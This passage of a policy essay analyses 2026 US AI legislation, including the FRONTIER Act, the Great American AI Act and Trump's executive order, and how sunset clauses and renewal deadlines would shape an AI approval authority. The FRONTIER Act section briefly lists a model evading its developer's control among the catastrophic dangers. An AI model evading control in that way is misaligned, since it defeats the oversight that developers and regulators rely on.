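The White House first considered something stricter. Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, floated an AI licensing system like the FDA's for new medicines. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the tech industry and other White House officials pushed back.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in early June, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this clause rules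 out an FDA for AI. An article in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have required permits anyway without a statute.

Within two weeks the government used other means to restrict two models. On June 12 the AI developer Anthropic announced that an export control directive had barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was so complicated to apply that Anthropic suspended access for every customer. The Cato Institute objected that officials had used an untried power after an obscure evaluation of an alleged safety flaw. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

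The testing program has been hard for outsiders to judge. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the program's rules were complete. A month later, the White House still had not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The rules were still secret in October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* described the program as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen the rules.

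The label is reasonable even though the program is voluntary. After June, a developer that refused to share a model had to consider that officials might restrict it anyway. But the program has no published standard for companies to meet and no date on which Congress must review it. The next president could end it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI. A sunset clause would add little to a program this easy to cancel, but it would matter much more for the laws that might replace the program.

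### The Great American AI Act: three years for almost everything

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a founding statute and $100 million a year for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that the center's authorities would then end.

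Most of the draft's other rules for advanced AI had the same three-year term. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of advanced models would have to report serious safety incidents.
- Large developers would have to hire private auditors, licensed by CAISI, to check every six months whether they followed the law and whether their precautions were adequate.
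- States could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

None of this would have created an approval authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

Three years is a short time to judge such a system. The first audits would have come within a year of enactment, so a committee that began work on renewal a year before the deadline would have had about three rounds of results. A review as long as Texas's would have had to begin around when the first audit reports arrived.

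At renewal, legislators would have had only some of the better evidence that Gersen expects. They would have learned whether developers published their plans and whether enough auditors existed, but much less about whether audits prevent disasters, since such disasters are rare even without audits.

#### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors said little about why they chose an end date. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest to explaining it when she said that the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to evolve" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This is the argument that a deadline secures legislators' attention. The stated purpose of the override was to give the federal government time to set up its own system of testing and oversight.

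Politics probably also influenced the 2026 draft's three-year term. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, then offered to make it five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts that attempt with the later draft, which covered fewer state laws for only three years. According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), Obernolte said in February that the earlier moratorium was never meant as a long-term solution. A shorter term was an obvious concession, given the evidence that temporary measures pass more easily.

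#### Objections from both directions

The concession did not satisfy critics of the override. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger AI rules, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms while Congress stalled. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state legislators were also worried. They had some reason to doubt that the override would expire after three years, given how often Congress renewed section 215 unchanged.

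The Cato Institute had the opposite worry. It liked much of the draft but feared that a system meant to guide the industry for years would depend on "volatile political winds" and might disappear after three. Yet Cato also published a version of Adler and Walker's case for regular reauthorization. Companies that have built their compliance around a set of rules may value stability more than the chance to escape them. Obernolte and Trahan had themselves argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy could only be "built to last" if both parties wrote it.

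#### Who would have needed a renewal

After a lapse, a few large states would have regulated developers. California and New York had already passed laws on the most advanced models, and Illinois's legislature had just done so. The states could have enforced these laws again once the override ended, unless they had repealed them in the meantime. In the earlier numerical example, by contrast, a lapse meant no oversight at all.

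Developers who mainly wanted one national set of rules would therefore have needed the renewal. Those who mainly disliked the federal audits might have preferred a lapse, but only slightly, because the Illinois law also requires outside audits. NetChoice, a tech industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime." If the industry shared that view, it would probably have tried to renew the override and weaken the audits.

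Safety groups would have wanted the reverse, renewing the testing center and audits and dropping the override. Because the provisions shared a deadline, each side had something to lose, which should have made a complete lapse less likely. The shared deadline also would have made it easy for legislators to avoid the argument by extending everything for a few months in a spending bill.

The draft would have extended the cyber information-sharing law, which companies already liked, through fiscal year 2035. That extension is about three times as long as the term for CAISI.

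### The FRONTIER Act: a permanent law with short orders

Seven weeks later the same sponsors turned the draft's rules on advanced models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and dropped the three-year limits. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no expiry date for itself, its audits or its override of state laws. None of the six sponsors mentioned the change in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

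| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal body in charge | CAISI, whose authorities end after three years | A new under secretary of commerce, with no end date |
| Duties to publish plans and report incidents | End after three years | No end date |
| Outside audits | End after three years | No end date |
| Override of state laws | Ends after three years unless renewed | No end date, but covers fewer subjects |
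| Power to restrict a dangerous model | None | Permanent, but each order expires |

The override now covers three subjects: what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Making the override and the federal duties permanent would remove the risk to developers that those state laws return, and the risk to supporters of regulation that the federal duties lapse.

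#### How an emergency order would expire

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

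The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary could then issue a final order, which would require written findings and end after 90 days. Each renewal could add up to 90 days and would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

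The secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is still in force, which leaves little time. If a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order ends on day 45, so the secretary has five days to issue a final order. An earlier request gives the secretary slightly longer, because the provisional order ends seven days after an early decision. If the secretary misses the deadline, another provisional order against the same conduct would require materially different facts.

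An order that survived this stage could last indefinitely, because the bill doesn't limit renewals. To keep a model off the market for a full year, the secretary would need the original final order and three renewals, each with a new finding.

These deadlines give the developer the advantage that Jefferson wanted for opponents of a law. The government has to keep justifying the restriction, or the model can return. There is a good case for this, because an emergency order could halt a company's main product on incomplete evidence, and the danger might disappear once the company fixed a flaw. The bill also requires the secretary to lift an order early if the risk has passed.

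These expiry dates, however, would give the power to block renewal to a cabinet secretary instead of a legislator. Congress would receive a copy of an order within three days but would play no part in renewing it, so a senator who wanted stricter oversight could not save an order that the secretary chose to drop. The secretary works for the president, whom a large developer could lobby every 90 days.

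The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict an advanced model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a repeat of the June export ban, but officials who cited another reason, such as ordinary export policy, could argue that the limit did not apply to them.

#### Yearly duties and a threshold that only rises

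Some of the bill's recurring deadlines apply to companies. Each large developer would have to register every year and pay a fee, and could not develop or operate an advanced model without a current registration. The form would cover information such as ownership and contact details, and officials could not refuse a registration on the grounds that a model was dangerous. Congress would never have to renew the fee, unlike the fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews, but the money would cover only the cost of the registration system.

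Officials would face reviews but no threat of expiry. The under secretary would have to review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year, and GAO would report annually on whether the private auditors were independent of the industry. This is close to what Kysar recommends.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the under secretary must review that threshold at least every two years. This review has a serious flaw because the under secretary may only raise the threshold. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations than that, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The bill has no expiry date that would force Congress to revisit it, and even if it had one, Congress might leave the threshold unchanged, as it did the formula in the Voting Rights Act.

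In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then reconsider the end dates.

### Bills closer to an approval authority

Other proposals would give the government more control before a model's release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before deployment, according to Fortune (2026). Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

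Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat, have also been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks. Developers would have to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September, so the public could not tell whether any of these powers would expire.

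A power to block releases is much closer to FDA approval than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are. But the reported terms suggest that companies could release a model unless the government objected, so a developer that expected an objection would have reason to welcome the power's expiry.

It is doubtful that any of these bills can pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. The incoming Democratic majorities will probably still need Trump's signature, and an end date might make a bill easier for him to accept. It would also give him or his successor a say in whether the law is renewed.

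### Utah's short term and Europe's automatic renewal

Utah put a sunset clause in the 2024 law that created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The law was due to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect, but in 2025 legislators moved the date to July 2027. In the same session they passed a separate bill that narrowed companies' duty to tell people when they were dealing with AI.

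Utah's office can give companies temporary relief from state rules while they test an AI product. Companies that use it would lose that relief if the office closed, whereas a developer facing an approval authority might gain if the authority closed. The office's first renewal is therefore weak evidence about how a stricter regulator would fare. A year was also too short for legislators to learn much about the office.

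The European Union's AI Act imposes permanent duties and grants one set of temporary powers. As adopted in 2024, it lets the European Commission amend certain technical parts of the law for five years, until August 2029. For example, the Commission can change the computing threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The powers are then extended automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire.

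If either body objected, the threshold would not change and developers would keep their existing duties, so a company that wanted to escape regulation would gain little from such a lapse. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, so it could respond if smaller models became more dangerous.

The act also requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can propose amendments, but the law stays in force whatever the Commission finds. Companies can lobby for changes at each review, but blocking a vote leaves the law as it is, so they need the Parliament and the Council to pass an amendment.

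### The industry's capacity to lobby at a deadline

The largest AI companies could easily afford to lobby over an approval authority's renewal. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. These sums are small compared with the companies' budgets for building models. An authority that could delay a model by several months would give them reason to spend far more on lobbying.

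Lobbying on AI had grown quickly even before then. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120 percent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 percent of them. The count covers lobbyists for anyone with an interest in AI, including firms that only use it, so most would not have worked on the approval of advanced models.

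Wei and colleagues also held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, experts said the industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which questions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy was the second most common answer, given in 13 interviews. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out smaller rivals. Most also thought the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

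The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models, but the main finding is still relevant to renewals. A deadline guarantees that Congress will discuss the regulator, but companies may strongly influence whether the discussion is about missed dangers or slow approvals, as drug makers do in their fee talks with the FDA.

Spending on elections has been larger, and the developers have not all been on the same side. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs stronger safeguards. Advocacy groups have also pressured individual legislators. In the week that Trahan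 released her draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Other groups therefore compete with the industry for influence, which weakens the advantage Olson described, and a split among developers would make it harder for any of them to control a renewal. But a single hostile developer could still stop a renewal that its rivals supported if it found one person with the power to block it.

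### Colorado: pressure before a law begins

In Colorado, the dispute was over when an AI law would start. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis had reservations about it and asked legislators to improve it before then.

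A start date favors a law's supporters, who are at a disadvantage under a sunset clause. The duties would begin unless legislators acted, so companies that wanted to change them needed a new bill, and supporters only had to block it. This helped the supporters in the 2025 regular session, when a bill to rewrite the law failed.

Polis then called a special session in August, mainly to close a budget gap, and legislators tried again. Negotiators came close to an agreement but could not settle who would be liable when an AI system discriminated. Legislators gave up on the rewrite and passed a bill that only moved the start date to June 30, 2026.

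This was much like a clean extension. Neither side had to accept the other's terms, and the new date fell after the 2026 regular session, so legislators had a few more months to rewrite the law. Companies had failed to change what the law required, but they avoided its duties for five more months.

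## How the wording of a renewal clause would change the result for AI

Delay helped companies in Colorado because their duties had not yet begun. At a renewal deadline, delay could help or hurt a developer, depending on which parts of the law expire if legislators do nothing. The stakes would also be different than in the earlier cases, because AI differs in several ways from medicines and chemicals.

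### Where the comparison with medicines and chemicals fails

A developer can change an AI model after release, whereas an approved medicine or chemical stays the same. Tests written for one generation of models may also miss the dangers of the next. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal limits of AI licensing, argues that federal rulemaking is too slow to keep up with more efficient training methods, so an AI regulator would have to review its rules often. This need for frequent review is a reason for short terms, although the paper also says that creating a new agency could take years.

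Only a handful of very rich companies would apply to an AI approval authority. The FDA collects fees from many drug makers, but an authority with five or six applicants could lose much of its income if one stopped applying. Penalties would also do less to deter companies this rich. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug makers obey the law because they can't sell without approval, whereas rich technology firms budget for fines each year. If the approval requirement lapsed and left only fines for harm done, developers would have much less reason to be careful.

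Wealthy developers might also defend the authority if it kept out smaller rivals. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that big firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delayed release, while start-ups and university labs cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed risk assessments and licensing before release in Senate testimony quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models. But no authority was delaying any of OpenAI's models when he testified.

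Few people outside the developers know how to test the most advanced models, so legislators would struggle to find independent reviewers and the authority would struggle to replace any staff it lost. A first renewal could also come too early to judge the authority fairly. Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the AI Now Institute project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. An AI approval authority might likewise have to produce much of the evidence legislators would need at its first renewal.

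The biggest difference is the harm that could happen during a lapse. A developer could offer a model to millions of people on the day the approval requirement expired. If it also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody could recall all the copies. A permanent requirement would prevent this, but an unapproved model might still do harm while on a company's servers, unlike an unapproved drug in a warehouse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early licensing proposal, points out that thieves can steal a model, or staff can leak it, before its release. It therefore suggests licences for developing the riskiest models as well as for deploying them.

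### One law in three drafts

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The law also overrides state laws on AI development. A review takes four months, and half as many reviewers would take twice as long. Fees pay for half of the reviewers. When the first renewal comes due, one developer has just finished a model that would earn $200 million a month. These figures are invented.

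| Draft | What expires | What a long lapse is worth to the developer | Who gains from delay | What a pivotal blocker could demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The approval requirement and the authority | A gain of $800 million | Developers with models awaiting approval | Easier tests, or fewer models covered |
| B | Only the fees | A loss of $800 million | Rivals with models already on sale | New safety powers |
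| C | The requirement, the authority and the override of state laws | A gain of $750 million if state laws stay as they are | Depends on the states | A longer override or stricter tests, depending on the blocker |

#### Draft A: the requirement and the authority expire

If the requirement lapses for even one day, the developer can release its model four months early, which is worth $800 million. Congress might renew the law a week later, but the model would already be in use. States could not impose their own requirement during the lapse, because this draft permanently overrides state laws.

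A blocker who wants little oversight is therefore in a very strong position, as in the earlier numerical example. A senator could threaten to block renewal unless the authority covered only the largest models, or unless models were approved automatically after 30 days. A senator who wanted stricter tests could not make the same threat, because a lapse would hurt that senator's own cause. Some developers might still want a renewal, especially if they had already won approval and feared that a rival's untested model would cause an accident.

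#### Draft B: only the fees expire

The developer still needs approval, but the authority has lost half of its reviewers. The review takes eight months instead of four, and the delay costs the developer $800 million. Applicants need the renewal, as they do with medicines, so someone who is blocking it and wants stricter oversight can ask for something in return, such as a power to order a model off the market.

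The pressure would build slowly, though, because the authority could probably operate for a while on fees it had already collected. Smaller fees would also create less pressure. If they paid for only a tenth of the reviewers, the review would take about 4.4 months, and the developer would lose only about $90 million. The EPA's chemical fees failed to force an agreement for much the same reason.

Draft B also has drawbacks. It would give developers a say in each new fee agreement and keep useful models from the public during a lapse. Out of Control argues that delaying an advanced model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because the delay could slow progress across the economy. That comparison is speculative, but a long lapse under draft B would certainly hurt people other than the developers.

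#### Draft C: oversight and the override expire together

If the federal law lapses, state laws apply again. This gives both sides a reason to renew, but only if the state laws are about as demanding as the federal one. The existing laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require approval. If they cost the developer $50 million, the developer still gains $750 million from a lapse.

Suppose instead that a large state had passed its own approval law, which the federal override had blocked, and that a state review took six months. If the developer would not launch without that state's customers, it would lose two months of sales, or $400 million. State legislators could therefore influence the federal renewal by deciding what would happen without it. The same companies could also pressure them into weakening their laws.

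Any law Congress passes may well resemble draft C, since negotiators in both chambers have paired federal oversight with an override of state laws. Stan reported that the main dispute in the Senate was over who would run the safety tests. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the House's June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

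All of those groups could try again at renewal. One group able to block renewal might insist on a longer override and another on tests run by government experts, so the most likely result is a short extension with no other changes.

### The length of the term

In 2003 Australia's federal parliament made most regulations expire after ten years, though several Australian states already used shorter terms. Stephen Argument, in *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*, quotes the official explanation that ten years would stop outdated rules from persisting and leave time to review the others, whereas a shorter term would take more resources.

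Ten years is too long for a technical rule about AI, such as the computing threshold that determines which models need approval. Legislators could renew the authority every eight years but require it to reconsider the threshold every two. The old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise, if the authority missed a deadline, the approval requirement would no longer cover any models. Something similar happened in 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which jurisdictions needed preclearance under the Voting Rights Act. Two years may still be tight, because the authority would have to invite public comment and prepare to defend the new threshold in court.

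The election calendar also matters. With a five-year term, deadlines alternate between election years and odd-numbered years. The FDA's fee renewals have followed this pattern without an obvious effect, but an AI renewal would probably be more partisan. If the first deadline fell in September 2031 and the term was four or eight years, every deadline would come in the year after a midterm election. The new Congress would have had almost nine months to work on a bill, and the next election would be more than a year away.

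Some supporters of the authority might prefer a deadline closer to an election, when voters are paying attention. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites two polls in which 52 and 70 percent of respondents supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance. But campaigning leaves less time for legislation, and companies can spend money on elections too. A four-year authorization would also give every president a chance to veto a renewal in each term.

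### A guaranteed vote and a timely review

Members of Congress dislike closing military bases in their own districts, and a 1977 law had made large closures nearly impossible. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) describes how Congress got around these obstacles in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. In the later rounds, the defense secretary proposed a list of bases and GAO checked the data behind it. An independent commission then held open hearings and could change the list. If the president accepted the commission's list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days.

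Opponents of a list could count on a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) explains that the committee had 20 days to act on a resolution of disapproval, after which any member could bring it to the floor. Members could debate it for at most two hours and could not propose amendments. One chamber voted on such a resolution in each of the five rounds, and all of them failed. The closest vote, in 2005, was 85 to 324.

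An AI law that copied the base-closure procedure exactly would let the authority continue unless Congress voted to end it. No one could threaten to let the authority lapse, but reformers couldn't use an expiry date to press for changes. The votes might be much closer than those on base closures, because each closure list affected only some members' districts.

Congress could instead keep the expiry date and guarantee a vote on renewal. A hostile committee chair could no longer keep the bill from reaching a vote, and a limit on debate would prevent a filibuster. The president could still veto the bill, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies.

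If members can't amend the bill, whoever writes it also gains power, as the committee did in the earlier numerical example. An independent commission would be a safer author than the committee, though developers would lobby over who served on it.

Neither chamber can firmly bind itself to hold the vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that a chamber can set aside such a procedure without passing a new law. In 2005, the House allowed only the majority leader or a designee to call up the resolution on base closures. Congress can also decline to use the procedure again. The authority for base closures expired in 2006, and Congress refused the Defense Department's 2015 request for a new round.

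The National Emergencies Act has had a weaker guarantee for decades. Every six months during an emergency, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. But the chambers have treated this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains. Skipping the vote has no effect on an emergency. More than 40 emergencies were still in force when the watchdog group POGO published *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* recommends that emergency powers expire automatically unless Congress extends them through a quick procedure.

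#### What British legislators knew when they voted

Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required ministers to ask the House of Commons every six months, so far as practicable, to keep the act's temporary powers. If members refused, the main powers would end within 21 days. Members voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, according to *Coronavirus Act renewal* (Fowler, 2021).

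Members had little chance to make an informed choice. The first debate lasted at most 90 minutes, and the second was combined with other pandemic business. *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) found that the government published its 68-page report only three days before the March vote. The report wrongly indicated that ministers would give up all of their extra power to keep certain fingerprints and DNA profiles. One member welcomed this in the debate, but the government did not correct the error until more than three weeks after the vote.

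A review of the AI authority should therefore appear at least several months before the deadline, so that outsiders have time to find mistakes. Its writers would need access to confidential test results. Legislators would also need a way to see those results, which many of those who voted on phone surveillance in 2011 did not have for the information relevant to their vote. The authority would also need published standards for the reviewers to apply. The Cato Institute has complained that under the current federal testing program, no one knows what would make a model safe enough to release. Reviewers could not judge the authority's decisions without knowing that.

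However, early notice doesn't guarantee that agencies will start work early. The Australian attorney-general must give parliament a list of expiring regulations about 18 months ahead, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. Stephen Argument, who advised a Senate committee that examined regulations, found that many agencies still left the work until the last minute. In March 2017 a minister reissued a ship safety code of more than 200 pages, unchanged, nine days before it would have expired.

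### Automatic extensions and wind-down periods

An automatic extension would prevent a lapse caused by a crowded calendar or an unrelated dispute, as in Texas in 2009 and 2017. Under draft A, it would also prevent a developer from using a one-day gap to release a model. But officials may treat the later date as the real deadline. Australia allows a regulation's expiry to be deferred once, by up to 12 months, if it would come at a bad time. Its Attorney-General's Department, which runs the expiry system, deferred the expiry of its own rules on government legal work. A year later the department was still not ready, and it issued new rules three days before the final deadline, saying it expected to update them further.

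Other officials used the extra time well. Australia's communications department deferred the expiry of the country's copyright regulations by a year, published a draft for comment and finished more than three months early.

A clause that allowed only one automatic one-year extension would postpone the threat of a lapse. Unlimited extensions would remove that threat, which would take leverage from opponents who want to block renewal but also from reformers, as with Texas's oil regulator.

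A wind-down period begins after the legislature fails to renew a power or decides to end it. The Coronavirus Act's wind-down period was 21 days, which was too short to make voting against renewal look safe. The health secretary warned members that rejecting renewal would end protections for tenants, online court hearings and full sick pay for people in isolation. Dawn Butler, an opposition member, replied that parliament could use the 21 days to pass a replacement. She had already introduced one, but it received no debating time. The Bingham Centre, a British research institute on the rule of law, concluded that members' only practical option was to continue the act.

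A year would be more realistic for an AI approval authority, provided the approval requirement and the money for reviewers also continued. But legislators would feel less pressure to act, as they have since section 702 expired in June while the surveillance continued. The law should also settle what happens to unfinished cases. The National Emergencies Act preserves pending proceedings and penalties for earlier conduct when an emergency ends. An AI law would also need to require developers to seek approval for any model they released during a gap, although approval would come too late for models whose weights had already been published.

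### Separate dates for separate powers

The motion covered every temporary provision at once, so British MPs could not keep sick pay and reject police powers. A parliamentary committee later criticized these "take it or leave it" votes, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. Ministers could end individual powers themselves, however, and had ended 13 provisions by October 2021. Fowler thinks they did this partly to reassure MPs before the renewal votes, even though the government was almost certain to win them.

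If each power expired on its own date, legislators could end, for example, an AI authority's power to demand trade secrets without risking its power to block a release. But they would face more deadlines, and companies would have more chances to lobby. Separate dates would be a serious mistake in draft C. If the override of state laws outlasted the federal approval requirement, developers could let the requirement lapse and keep the override. If the override expired first, supporters of state regulation could let it lapse and keep the approval requirement.

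#### Expiry of individual rules and approvals

Australia's system applies to regulations, not agencies. By 2017, official lists of expiring regulations had included 2,024. The government let 413 expire, repealed 340 and replaced 462. More than a third therefore ended without a replacement, which is far higher than the share of agencies Texas has abolished. But this count treats an obsolete notice the same as a major set of regulations, and some of the most important regulations never faced expiry.

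In 2016 the Australian government exempted its migration regulations from expiry, which was due in 2018. A minister argued that rewriting them would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders. The immigration department instead had to review the regulations every ten years, but did not have to publish the results. The Senate's committee objected for months, then let the exemption stand. The next year the government exempted 17 more sets of regulations, including the main ones for companies. In June 2021 the Senate amended its standing orders to clarify how its committee should examine exemptions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Annual Report 2021*.

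Large AI developers could make the same arguments about cost and uncertainty. If an AI authority could exempt its own rules from expiry, companies would concentrate on getting exemptions for the rules they liked. Requiring a vote in Congress for each exemption would be safer.

Approvals for individual models could expire too. A developer might have to apply again after two years, which would let the authority use its latest tests on older models without waiting for Congress. Expiring approvals would put the burden on developers, unlike the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Renewals would also take up reviewers' limited time. If the authority approved 20 new models a year and developers renewed each of them once, it would eventually have 40 applications a year. A quick check for unchanged models would reduce the work, but developers would then argue over what counts as a change.

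### Disclosure of lobbying during a renewal

Lobbyists in Washington already report their work every quarter, but a report on the final weeks before a renewal vote may not appear until after it, and lobbyists don't have to disclose which changes a company wanted. Texas's reports on its oil regulator were more useful because they listed who had supported and opposed each proposal.

An AI law could require developers to publish, within a few days, any amendment they propose to legislators or the authority. Public consultations already reveal some of this information. For example, Catholic Health Australia's *Consultation on the remaking of private health insurance instruments* sets out a hospital group's position on seven sets of rules that will expire in 2027. But a company chooses what to put in a public submission and may ask for something else in private meetings.

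Disclosure would also have drawbacks. Small advocacy groups would find frequent reports harder to produce than OpenAI or Google would, and developers might object that disclosing a proposed amendment would reveal details of an unreleased model. There is little evidence that disclosure changes votes. The proposed limits on fundraising by Texas's oil regulators failed even though the public could see who opposed them.
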